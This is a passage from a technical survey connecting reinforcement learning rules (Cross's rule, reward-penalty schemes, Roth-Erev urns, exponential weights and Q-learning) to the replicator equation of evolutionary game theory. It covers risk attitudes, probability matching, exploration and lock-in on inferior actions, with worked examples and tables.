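Their first proposition states that a rule is monotonically risk averse if and only if it is impartial and the new probability of each unchosen action is a convex function of the payoff. A convex curve bends upwards, so its average over a gamble is at least as high as its value at the gamble's average payoff. Since the probabilities sum to one, the new probability of the chosen action must be a concave function of the payoff, so each extra unit of payoff adds no more to that probability than the one before.

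The proof is easiest to follow with one safe action and one risky action. Let L(r) be the probability of the safe action after the learner has taken the risky one and received r. For any impartial rule,

expected change in p(safe) = p(risky) × [average of L over the risky payoffs − average of L over the safe payoffs]

The bracket contains two averages of the same curve. If the curve is convex, the more spread-out payoffs give the higher average, so the safe action gains. If it is concave, the safe action loses and the rule is risk seeking. If it is a straight line, the difference is zero whenever the two actions have the same average payoff. Oyarzun and Sarin found that the risk-neutral rules are exactly the unbiased ones.

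Oyarzun and Sarin note that a concave response for the chosen action is not enough, in general, to make a rule settle on the safest action, even when the rule learns slowly.

Often no action is the safest in this sense, because the riskier one pays more on average. Whether the higher average is worth the risk then depends on how risk averse one is. Suppose the safe action always pays 0.36 and the risky one pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 0.5. The learner starts out equally likely to choose either action and has a step size of 0.1. It follows either Cross's rule or a version that replaces the payoff with its square root.

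| Event | Chance | Change in p(safe), using the payoff | Change in p(safe), using its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe action, receives 0.36 | 0.50 | +0.018 | +0.030 |
| Takes the risky action, receives 1 | 0.25 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Takes the risky action, receives 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | −0.0035 | +0.0025 |

The two rules differ only in how strongly they respond to a payoff of 0.36, since they respond identically to 0 and 1, but this difference reverses the direction of learning. If the steps are small, the first learner will probably end up always taking the risky action, and the second always taking the safe one. The second learner then earns 0.36 per trial when it could have averaged 0.5. It would settle on any safe payoff above 0.25, because the square root of that payoff would exceed 0.5, the average square root of the risky payoffs.

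A person who values money by its square root and knows the odds would make the same choice as the second learner. Oyarzun and Sarin proved that this works for any continuous utility function, that is, any continuous scale of how much each amount of money is worth to someone. For each such function there is a learning rule that, in a slow enough version, has as high a chance as one likes of ending up with the choices of an expected utility maximizer who knows the payoff distributions. Their simplest construction replaces the payoff r in Cross's rule with v(r), where v is the utility function rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If vᵢ is the average of v(r) for action i, and v̄ is the learner's current average over all its actions, then

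expected change in pᵢ = α pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)

This is the replicator equation with average utility in place of average payoff. The "utility" is just the rate at which the rule converts money into changes of probability. The learner has no utility function to consult and no beliefs about the odds. Predicting what it will come to choose therefore requires knowing how the rule converts payoffs, as well as the payoffs themselves.

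The conversion can be hard to recognize in a rule as written. James March simulated several learning rules from psychology in 1996, and one of them multiplies the probability of the unchosen action by (1 − k)ʳ after a payoff of r. The constant k, a number between 0 and 1, seems to set how fast the learner adjusts. Oyarzun and Sarin showed that slow versions of this rule lead to the choices of someone with constant absolute risk aversion, a standard utility function in economics, and that the degree of risk aversion is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − k). So k also determines which action the learner comes to favour. In the example above, v(r) is 1 − (1 − k)ʳ:

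| k | v of the safe payoff, 0.36 | Average v of the risky payoffs | Action that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Risky |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Safe |

Changing the unit of money for the payoffs would have a similar effect, since multiplying every r by ten is equivalent to multiplying the degree of risk aversion by ten. Under Cross's rule, a change of units affects only the speed of learning.

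These results apply to actions whose odds the learner has to discover by trying them. Oyarzun and Sarin say that the results have no implications for how people choose among gambles with known odds, and do not explain where ordinary risk preferences come from. A person could learn cautiously from experience and still accept a favourable bet when told the odds.

### When failure shifts probability to the other action

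In all the versions of Cross's rule so far, a payoff of zero leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Many learning models also include punishment. In the linear reward-penalty scheme for two actions, a success moves the chosen action's probability a fraction α of the way to one, as under Cross's rule, and a failure moves it the same fraction of the way to zero. The other action gains what the chosen one loses.

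Let the first action succeed with probability s₁ and the second with probability s₂. Successes contribute the usual replicator term to the expected motion, α p₁p₂(s₁ − s₂). Failures contribute a second term. The learner takes the first action and fails with probability p₁(1 − s₁), which costs that action α p₁. It takes the second action and fails with probability p₂(1 − s₂), which gives the first action α p₂. Altogether,

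expected change in p₁ = α p₁p₂(s₁ − s₂) + α [p₂²(1 − s₂) − p₁²(1 − s₁)]

The squares appear because an action that the learner takes often has more chances to fail and loses more probability each time it fails. The second term therefore works against whichever action has become common. The table gives both terms, divided by α, for success rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

| p₁ | Replicator term | Failure term | Total |
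|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.084 | +0.316 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | +0.084 | −0.084 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.036 | −0.236 | −0.2 |

The replicator term is always positive and on its own would lead the learner to always choose the better action. With the failure term added, the total expected change in p₁ is α(0.7 − p₁), so the learner settles around p₁ = 0.7. There it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per trial, compared with 0.70 for always choosing the better action.

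Psychologists call this probability matching, because the learner chooses an action as often as that action succeeds. They first observed it in experiments in which people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will occur. *Probability matching* (Norman and Yellott, 1966) reports that when the outcomes did not depend on the predictions, people generally came to predict an outcome about as often as it occurred. A person who wanted to be right as often as possible would always predict the more common outcome.

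The linear model behind the reward-penalty scheme predicts this behaviour. In a prediction experiment, each outcome moves the probability of predicting that outcome a fixed fraction of the way to one, whatever the person had predicted. If the first outcome occurs on 70 per cent of trials, the average probability of predicting it approaches 0.7. With a starting probability of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the average reaches 0.63 after ten trials and 0.68 after twenty. Norman and Yellott also proved a converse for rules that treat the two outcomes symmetrically and whose next probability depends only on the current probability and the outcome. Among these, only the linear rules keep a group's average at the matching value whenever it starts there.

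The example with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 is equivalent to such an experiment. The first action succeeds on 70 per cent of the trials on which the learner takes it, and the second fails on 70 per cent of the trials on which the learner takes that one. Both outcomes move the learner towards the first action. In a prediction experiment, moving to the other action after a failure makes some sense, because a wrong prediction means the other one would have been right. In most environments, however, the failure of one action is no evidence that another would have succeeded.

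For other success rates, the learner settles where the two actions produce equal numbers of failures on average. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the probability of the first action at that point as c₂/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the two failure rates. The learner does poorly when both actions usually fail. With success rates of 0.2 and 0.1, it takes the better action only 53 per cent of the time and earns 0.153, barely more than the 0.150 it would earn by tossing a coin. But if the better action succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, the learner loses less than 5 per cent of what it could have earned. Smaller steps don't reduce the loss, because the step size multiplies both terms of the expected motion. Armstrong proved that with suitably shrinking steps the learner converges to the same mixture.

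A rule that settles on a mixture of unequal actions cannot be absolutely expedient. In the example, a learner at p₁ = 0.9 has an expected payoff of 0.66, which the rule then lowers towards 0.58. Narendra and Thathachar class the reward-penalty scheme as merely expedient, since it still beats random choice. They remark that if the rule instead leaves the probabilities unchanged after a failure, its performance can come as close to the optimum as one likes, provided the steps are small enough.

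With three or more actions it also matters how a rule divides up the probability that a failed action loses. The standard reward-penalty scheme divides it equally among the others, while a rule that Armstrong analyses divides it in proportion to their current probabilities. The two coincide when there are only two actions. For success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, they settle as follows:

| Division of the lost probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average payoff |
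|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.652 | 0.217 | 0.130 | 0.80 |
| Proportional | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 |

A learner using the proportional rule stops taking the worst action but still takes the second-best a quarter of the time. Armstrong shows that the rule's expected motion has the form of a replicator equation, although each action's payoff in that equation depends on how often the learner takes it.

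### Aspiration levels

A payoff of 0.5 might count as a success for a learner used to 0.3 and a failure for one used to 0.8. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) studied a learner with an aspiration level. Payoffs above this level reinforce the action just taken, and payoffs below it make the learner less likely to repeat that action. The level moves over time towards the payoffs the learner receives.

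In a simple version with two actions, a payoff r above the aspiration level h moves the chosen action's probability a fraction α(r − h) of the way to one, and a payoff below h moves it a fraction α(h − r) of the way to zero. Suppose that one action always yields 0.6 and the other always yields 0.4. If h stays at zero, this is Cross's rule. If h stays at 0.8, both payoffs fall below it, so each action becomes less likely whenever it is chosen. The better action loses a smaller fraction of its probability each time, but the learner chooses it more often. The two effects balance when the learner chooses the better action about 59 per cent of the time, which gives an average payoff of 0.52.

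If the aspiration level can adjust, it falls from 0.8 towards the payoffs received until it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. From then on, only the better action satisfies the learner, so the learner moves to it permanently. Börgers and Sarin conclude that adjustment may improve long-run performance by preventing the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best available action.

Adjusting the aspiration level can also do harm when payoffs are random. Börgers and Sarin show in the working-paper version of *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration* that, in a large class of decision problems, it creates probability matching and so leads to lasting departures from the highest expected payoff. The actions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 are an example if a success pays 1 and a failure pays 0. An aspiration level that follows the learner's average payoff will lie between 0 and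 1, so every failure falls short of it, even a failure of the better action. In the small-step limit, the learner settles at about p₁ = 0.68, with an aspiration level and average payoff of 0.57. With the aspiration level fixed at zero, it would have followed the replicator equation to the better action and earned 0.70.

In the working paper behind the 1997 theorem, Börgers and Sarin had already shown that when the conditions for the replicator limit fail, the replicator process still plays an important part, but probability matching also affects behaviour. With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, a learner with an aspiration level of 0.5 comes to choose the better action every time, but if only the aspiration level is changed, to 0.8, the learner chooses that action just 59 per cent of the time.

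## Learning rules that keep running scores

The rules so far change a learner's choice probabilities directly. Many rules in economics and machine learning instead store a score for each action, revise the scores after each trial, and compute the choice probabilities from them. Whether such a rule leads to the replicator equation depends on how it converts scores into probabilities and how it treats the scores of actions the learner did not take.

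### Accumulated payoffs

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used a rule of this kind in the 1990s to explain how people learn to play games in the laboratory. Each action starts with a positive score. When the learner takes an action, it adds the payoff to that action's score. The probability of choosing an action is its score divided by the sum of the scores. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, describes the learner's choices as draws from an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per action. The learner draws a ball at random, takes the action of that colour, and adds a number of balls of that colour equal to the payoff.

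Let Sᵢ be the score of action i and S the total. If the learner takes action i and receives r, then

pᵢ becomes (Sᵢ + r)/(S + r) = pᵢ + [r/(S + r)] (1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ becomes Sⱼ/(S + r) = pⱼ − [r/(S + r)] pⱼ, for every other action j

This is Cross's rule with the fraction r/(S + r) in place of αr. Once the total is large compared with a single payoff, the fraction is close to r/S, and so

expected change in pᵢ ≈ (1/S) pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

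The rule therefore gives the replicator equation with a step size of 1/S, plus an error that Ianni bounds. With scores of 5, 3 and 2 and the usual payoffs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the probability of the first action changes by −0.0074 on average, compared with −0.0080 from the replicator term alone. The error arises because r/(S + r) is slightly concave in the payoff r. By Oyarzun and Sarin's criterion, this makes the learner mildly risk averse at first, but the effect fades as S grows.

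The growing total also slows learning down. Psychologists call this pattern, in which people improve quickly at first and then more slowly, the power law of practice. Suppose the total starts at 10 and the average payoff stays near 0.5. The first unit of the replicator equation's time then takes about 13 trials, and the eleventh about 1,900. A Cross learner with a step size of 0.1 needs ten trials for every unit. Ianni points out that rescaling the urn to the same number of balls after every trial would stop the steps from shrinking and make the model analogous to Börgers and Sarin's. The shrinking steps matter most for where a learner ends up in the long run, which the next section covers. In a game, each player's speed also depends on its own total, so two players with different payoff histories can leave the path that the two-population equations give.

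Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found that reinforcement learning with experimentation and stochastic fictitious play both have an expected motion that is a perturbed form of the replicator equation, so in many cases they behave alike in the long run. Economists had treated the two as rivals because they use different information. A reinforcement learner responds only to its own payoffs, while a fictitious player forms beliefs from its opponents' past choices and usually picks the best reply.

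### Exponential weights

Another family of rules makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score:

pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₙ))

Machine-learning researchers call this conversion softmax. Suppose first that the learner sees what every action would have paid, as an investor can look up the day's return on every fund and not only on the one held. Each score then grows at the rate uᵢ. Taking logarithms,

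ln pᵢ = Sᵢ − ln(exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₙ))

The first term on the right grows at the rate uᵢ. The second grows at the rate p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, which is ū. The proportional growth rate of pᵢ is therefore uᵢ − ū, and this is the replicator equation.

On each trial, the learner multiplies each probability by exp(αuᵢ) and rescales the results to sum to one, so the rule is also called multiplicative weights. Starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with a step size of 0.1, one trial gives 0.4920, 0.3072 and 0.2008. These match the population shares in the first section after 0.1 units of time to four decimal places. If the payoffs are fixed, the match is exact for any step size, because the solution of the replicator equation is proportional to pᵢ(0) exp(uᵢt). In a game, the payoffs change as the other players learn, so a close match still requires small steps. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in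 Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, trace the rule to work on online learning by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth, and credit Aldo Rustichini with noting its relation to the replicator equation for a single learner.

A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took has a problem. If it simply adds that payoff to the chosen action's score, the score grows at the average rate pᵢuᵢ, because the learner takes the action only a fraction pᵢ of the time. The limiting equation is then

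dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [pᵢuᵢ − (p₁²u₁ + p₂²u₂ + … + pₙ²uₙ)]

An action can now gain probability merely because the learner takes it often. If two actions have payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, a learner that starts by taking the worse one more than 60 per cent of the time will, on average, become more likely to take it.

The remedy is to divide the payoff by the action's probability before adding it to the score. The score of action i then changes by uᵢ/pᵢ on a fraction pᵢ of the trials, which averages to uᵢ per trial, as if the learner had seen every payoff. For small steps, each update then changes the probabilities as Cross's rule does. Raising the score of action i by αr/pᵢ raises its probability by about (αr/pᵢ) × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = αr(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability by about αr pⱼ. Roth and Erev's rule has a similar correction built in. Adding r to the score Sᵢ raises the logarithm of that score by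 about r/Sᵢ, which equals r/(pᵢS), so a payoff has a larger effect when the action is rare.

Dividing by a small probability makes the learner erratic, however. Suppose an action with a probability of 0.01 yields 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The score rises by 5, which raises the action's probability to 0.60 in one trial, compared with 0.06 under Cross's rule. Bauer and colleagues show that any softmax update of the chosen action's score is equivalent to Cross's rule with a transformed payoff. In this example, the transformation turns 0.05 (the step size times the payoff) into about 0.59. The two rules have the same small-step limit, but the softmax learner needs much smaller steps to stay near that limit when some actions are rare.

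### Other ways of converting scores

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm treat softmax as one case of a general scheme. The learner adds up the payoffs of each action and then chooses the probabilities that make

p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ − h(p)

as large as possible. Without the penalty h, the learner would always take the action with the highest score. The penalty keeps the choice spread out, and its shape determines the limiting equation. If h is the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ, the best probabilities are those of softmax, and the scheme gives the replicator equation.

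If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the learner picks the list of probabilities closest to its list of scores. Suppose k actions currently have positive probability. Each of these probabilities then changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = uᵢ − (the sum of the payoffs of those k actions)/k

The factor pᵢ has disappeared, so the probability of a rare action grows as fast as that of a common one with the same payoff. The average subtracted is also no longer weighted by the probabilities. Game theorists call this equation the projection dynamics. The table compares it with the replicator equation and with the softmax rule that omits the division.

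| Action | Payoff | Probability | Replicator equation | Softmax without the division | Projection dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.080 | −0.010 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.072 | +0.018 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.008 | −0.008 | 0 |

Under the projection dynamics, the first action's probability reaches zero after 2.5 units of time and the third's after 4.5, and the learner then always takes the best action. Under the replicator equation, the probabilities of inferior actions keep shrinking but never reach zero. A projection learner can return to an action it has dropped, because it keeps adding to that action's score. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a family of penalties that connects the two cases. In the resulting equations, pᵢ is raised to the power 2 − q, so q = 1 gives the replicator equation and q = 2 gives the projection dynamics.

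Some rules keep the direction of the replicator equation and change only its speed. In the polynomial weights algorithm, which Bloembergen and colleagues include in their survey, the learner multiplies the weight of each action by 1 − αlᵢ, where the loss lᵢ is u_max − uᵢ and u_max is the best available payoff. After rescaling, the change in pᵢ is α pᵢ(uᵢ − ū) divided by 1 − α(u_max − ū). The divisor is the same for every action and approaches one as α approaches zero.

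### Q-learning and the mutation term

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced, is one of the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning. Its scores are estimates of what each action is worth, not totals. In its simplest form, with no future to consider, the learner takes action i, receives r, and moves the score a fraction α of the way to the payoff:

Qᵢ becomes Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ)

The learner then makes pᵢ proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T). The temperature T sets how much the learner explores. A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, and a low one puts almost all the probability on the action with the highest score.

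Karl Tuyls and co-authors derived a limiting equation for this learner in 2003. Suppose every score changes at the rate α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). The same steps as for exponential weights give

(dpᵢ/dt)/pᵢ = (α/T) [(uᵢ − ū) − (Qᵢ − Q̄)]

where Q̄ is the average score, weighted by the probabilities. Under softmax, Qᵢ − Q̄ equals T times the difference between ln pᵢ and its weighted average. Substituting,

dpᵢ/dt = (α/T) pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − α pᵢ [ln pᵢ − (p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)]

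The first term is the replicator equation. The second raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, and on its own it would make all the actions equally likely. Tuyls and co-authors called the two terms selection and mutation, since mutation also keeps a population varied when selection would make it uniform. The comparison is loose in one respect. Mutation in a population can produce a type that has no members, but here the second term contains the factor pᵢ, so it could not bring back an action whose probability was zero. (Softmax never lets a probability reach zero, so this does not arise for the learner.)

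The learner comes to rest when the two terms cancel for every action. This requires uᵢ − T ln pᵢ to be the same for all of them, so

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / (exp(u₁/T) + … + exp(uₙ/T))

With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities is e¹, or about 2.72, so the learner takes the better action 73 per cent of the time.

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Average payoff |
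|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.552 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.573 |
| 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.599 |

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) point out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that physicists call this formula the Gibbs distribution. For fixed payoffs, it maximizes the expected payoff plus T times the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy term is the same penalty that gives softmax in Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's scheme. Running totals keep growing and eventually outweigh the penalty, whereas payoff estimates stay bounded, so the penalty always affects the choice probabilities.

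Whether a learner keeps totals or estimates affects the guarantees it can have. In *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) treat a learner as a filter that turns payoffs into scores, followed by softmax. If the filter adds up all past payoffs, the result is the replicator equation, and the learner's total payoff never falls more than a constant below that of the best fixed action. If the filter gives old payoffs less and less weight, as Q-learning does, this guarantee fails. In the example with a temperature of 0.1, the learner falls behind by another 0.027 on every trial.

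### How well the equation predicts Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the score of the action taken, so the average rate of change of Qᵢ is αpᵢ(uᵢ − Qᵢ), with a factor pᵢ that the derivation above leaves out. Michael Kaisers and Tuyls identified this discrepancy in 2010 and kept the equation but changed the algorithm, dividing each update by the probability of the action. Exponential weights needs the same correction when the learner sees only the chosen payoff. Kaisers's thesis, *Learning against Learning*, defends the choice by arguing that the idealized equation behaves better than the original algorithm. In practice, the modified algorithm, called frequency-adjusted Q-learning, caps the correction so that a score never moves by more than α(r − Qᵢ), and it therefore doesn't match the equation for actions rare enough to trigger the cap. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*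 accordingly states the equation as a theorem for the frequency-adjusted algorithm and as an approximation for the ordinary one.

For a single learner with fixed payoffs, leaving out pᵢ changes the path but not the rest point, because each score still approaches its action's average payoff, at its own rate. In games the omission can matter far more. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, compared the equation with actual runs of two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator nothing. The step size was 0.01 and the temperature 1. The equation predicts that both players settle within a few hundred trials on cooperating about 23 per cent of the time.

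When the learners considered only the current payoff, their paths differed from the prediction but ended near the predicted point. Goll and colleagues then gave them a discount factor of 0.8, so that each update moved a score toward the payoff plus 0.8 times the learner's highest current score, and the runs no longer settled. In one run, the players appeared to have learned to cooperate and did so for about two million trials. Then cooperation collapsed, and they began to alternate in a cycle that never ended.

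The discount factor adds the same amount to the target of every score. If all the scores were updated together, this amount would cancel, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. But a Q-learner that mostly defects keeps its score for defecting up to date and leaves its score for cooperating far behind. Once the neglected score catches up, the player changes its behaviour, which changes the other player's targets. Goll and colleagues put the factor pᵢ back into the equations and reproduced both the long spell of cooperation and the cycles. Their model has the same rest point as the simpler equation, but at a temperature of 1 the point becomes unstable when the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. The model must also track all four scores, since the same choice probabilities can lead to different futures if the scores started at different levels. *An Evolutionary Computation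 Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* keeps a similar factor for whole populations, using the population's average choice probability.

Goll and colleagues' results are evidence against treating the equation as a general substitute for Q-learning, although it is debatable whether a discount factor belongs in a game with only one situation, and they note that several studies set it to zero. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) uses the replicator equation as such a substitute, citing Kianercy and Galstyan for a derivation that takes the limit of continuous time, assumes little experimentation, and replaces random payoffs with averages. But a Q-learner that seldom experiments rarely updates the scores of its less favoured actions, so neglecting how often each action is tried matters most in that case.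 Kianercy and Galstyan assume that the learner samples its actions and averages their payoffs before each update.

A learner can meet that assumption by gathering more experience before it changes its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, Barfuss (2020) had learners hold their choice probabilities fixed for a batch of trials and then update every score from the averages. As the batches grew from 50 trials to 500 and 5,000, the learners' paths came closer to the equation's, but a hundred updates at the largest size took 505,000 trials. Replaying remembered trials cut this to 5,100. Replay worked for a single learner but not for two learners playing each other, because a player's memory did not record the opponent's actions. Barfuss concludes that an infinite population in the evolutionary model corresponds to an infinite memory in the learning model.

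### What exploration does to stability

The replicator equations for two or more populations have no mixed-strategy equilibrium that attracts every nearby starting point, as Matching Pennies illustrates. A mutation term can change this. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that in two-player, two-action games, the Q-learning equation converges to a rest point at any temperature above zero.

That rest point is generally not a Nash equilibrium, and a small change in temperature can remove it. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, the critical temperature is about 0.32 by Kianercy and Galstyan's condition. At a temperature of 0.30, two players can settle on hunting stag 94 per cent of the time. At 0.35 this rest point no longer exists, and players who start there gradually hunt stag less often, until they do so on about 0.3 per cent of trials.

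A learner does not need scores to have a mutation term. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2023) obtains one from Bush and Mosteller's kind of learning when players sometimes take an action by mistake. The mutation-bias learning of Bauer and colleagues, introduced above as Cross's rule with a constant pull towards a fixed mix of actions, has the limit

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) + M(cᵢ − pᵢ)

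where cᵢ is the probability of action i in the fixed mix and M is the strength of the pull. Unlike the term in the Q-learning equation, this one is positive even when pᵢ is zero, as mutation in a population would be. With payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, an equal mix and M = 0.05, the learner settles on taking the better action 81 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, suitable settings bring the learners back again and again to within any chosen distance of the equilibrium.

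Bauer and colleagues also tested mutation-bias learning against frequency-adjusted Q-learning and two other algorithms. In Matching Pennies all four approached the equilibrium, and mutation-bias learning was the slowest, taking about 500,000 trials. All four also succeeded in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors. In a version with five actions, some runs of frequency-adjusted Q-learning stopped approaching the equilibrium, and with nine actions only mutation-bias learning still reached it reliably. Part of the reason may be that softmax learners make large jumps after taking a rare action. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the failing algorithms might have succeeded with other settings, and note that no one has proved which settings would work. Earlier papers had argued informally that frequency-adjusted Q-learning follows its equation, but had not proved it for random payoffs. Mutation-bias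 learning, the simplest rule, also has limits. In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, all four algorithms cycled, as the equation for mutation-bias learning predicts.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* extends the analysis to games in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next. Each learner keeps a score for every action in every situation and adjusts its choice probabilities much more slowly than its scores, so the scores are nearly up to date whenever the probabilities change. In the limit, the probabilities in each situation follow a replicator term plus η times the entropy term from Q-learning. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities then changes at a rate equal to the difference between the actions' values, minus η times the logarithm itself. Without exploration (η = 0), the logarithm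 adds up all past differences, while with exploration the effect of each difference fades over a time of about 1/η.

The simulations used a step size of 0.01 for the scores and one ten-millionth for the probabilities. In a Matching Pennies game with two situations, they stayed close to the equation's solutions when players cared little or moderately about the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no exploration, the simulations and the equation agreed only at first, because the equation was chaotic and magnified small differences. Setting η to 0.1 removed the chaos, and the equation's solutions converged to an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where any defection ruined the environment for a while, players with weak exploration learned to cooperate from only about half of the starting points. With moderate exploration they learned to cooperate from all of them, because exploration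 weakened the habit of defecting, but too much exploration also weakened the habit of cooperating.

| Rule | Limiting equation | Is the match exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and Erev's accumulated payoffs | Replicator equation with step size 1/S | Up to an error that fades as the total S grows |
| Exponential weights, all payoffs seen | Replicator equation | Yes, and for any step size if payoffs are fixed |
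| Exponential weights, only the chosen payoff seen | Replicator form with pᵢuᵢ in place of uᵢ | No |
| The same, with payoffs divided by pᵢ | Replicator equation | Yes in the small-step limit, but with large jumps for rare actions |
| Polynomial weights | Replicator equation, with a common factor that alters the speed | Yes in direction, and in speed as the steps shrink |
| Running totals with a squared penalty | Projection dynamics | No |
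| Q-learning with softmax | Replicator equation plus an entropy term | No; the rest point agrees, but its stability may not |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | Replicator equation plus an entropy term | Yes for the expected motion, except where the cap applies |
| Mutation-bias learning | Replicator equation plus M(cᵢ − pᵢ) | Yes, proved for any finite time |

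## Small steps and long runs: when a learner settles on the wrong action

Börgers and Sarin's theorem applies over a fixed length of time as the learning steps shrink toward zero. A real learner takes steps of nonzero size and may continue for any number of trials. If payoffs are fixed, the replicator equation leads to the best action from any start that gives that action some probability. A learner following Cross's rule may instead settle permanently on a worse action, an outcome called lock-in, however small its steps are.

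### How lock-in happens

Suppose a learner with a step size of 1 chooses between two actions, each with a starting probability of one half. The worse action always pays 0.5 and the better one always pays 1. Each time the learner takes the worse action, the probability of the better one halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on. If the learner has taken the worse action on every trial so far, it does so again on trial k with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The chance that it never takes anything else is

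(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) … ≈ 0.289

In the other 71 per cent of runs the learner tries the better action at some point, and the payoff of 1 immediately makes it certain to choose that action from then on. So in 29 per cent of runs the learner permanently earns half of what it could.

The product depends only on the starting probabilities and on a, the step size times the payoff of the worse action. If the better action starts with probability q, its probability after k repeats of the worse one is q(1 − a)ᵏ. Over an endless run, these probabilities add up to q/a. Because that total is finite, the infinite product stays above zero. The one exception is when the worse action pays nothing, because a is then zero and taking that action does not reduce the probability of the better one. Smaller steps make an unbroken run far less likely but never impossible. With a = 0.1 and q = 0.5,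 the product is 0.0028. The product is only a minimum for the chance of lock-in, since a learner can try the better action a few times and still abandon it.

If both actions give positive payoffs, the learner is certain to end up repeating one of them forever. On any trial, at least one action has a probability of one half or more, and the chance that the learner takes that action on every later trial is at least some fixed positive number. The same bound applies after each deviation, so the probability that the learner keeps deviating forever is zero. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, proved a corresponding result for payoffs of 0 and 1. They showed that at any constant step size the learner's choice probabilities converge to a single action, and that this is the worse action with positive probability if that action has any chance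 of success.

This happens even though the probability of the better action always rises on average. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 0.6, the worse one gives 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. Once the probability of the better action has fallen to 0.01, the learner chooses the worse action with probability 0.99, which lowers the probability of the better one to 0.0096. With probability 0.01 it chooses the better action, which raises that probability to 0.0694. The average is 0.0102, slightly above 0.01, as the replicator equation predicts. But the whole increase comes from the rare trials on which the learner chooses the better action, and each trial on which it chooses the worse one makes those trials less likely.

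Under Cross's rule, the average probability of the best action rises on every trial but can level off below one. In the example with payoffs of 0.5 and 1, the average probability of the better action goes from 0.5 to 0.625, 0.672 and 0.692, and approaches 0.711. Narendra and Thathachar recount that early papers reported the linear reward-inaction scheme, which is Cross's rule with payoffs of 0 and 1, to be optimal. Because the average keeps rising and cannot exceed one, engineers had concluded that it must approach one.

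Some general theorems about random processes rule out convergence to an unstable rest point, but they require random noise that keeps pushing the process away from it. They don't rule out convergence to the worse action, which Lamberton and colleagues call a "noiseless trap" because the variance of the learner's next change falls to zero as the learner approaches certainty.

### The order of the two limits

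A learner's predicted long-run behavior can depend on the order in which we take two limits. We can let the step size go to zero first, which gives the replicator equation, and then let time go to infinity. Or we can let time go to infinity at a fixed step size, and then let the step size go to zero.

The simplest case is a choice between two actions that both always pay 0.5. The expected motion is zero, so under the replicator equation a learner that starts at one half stays there. A Cross learner moves away, because every trial changes its probabilities and nothing pulls them back toward one half. The average value of p(1 − p), which is zero only when the learner is certain, shrinks by the factor 1 − α²/4 on every trial. It halves about every 277 trials with a step size of 0.1, and about every 28,000 with 0.01. However small the step size, the learner eventually settles on one action, and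 either is equally likely.

If one action pays more than the other, the two orders agree. Lamberton and colleagues proved that the chance of locking in to the worse action goes to zero as the step size does. But the chance is not zero at any particular step size, and the smaller the difference in payoffs, the more the choice resembles one between equal actions. How reliably the equation predicts a learner's long-run behavior therefore depends on the learner's step size relative to the payoff gap.

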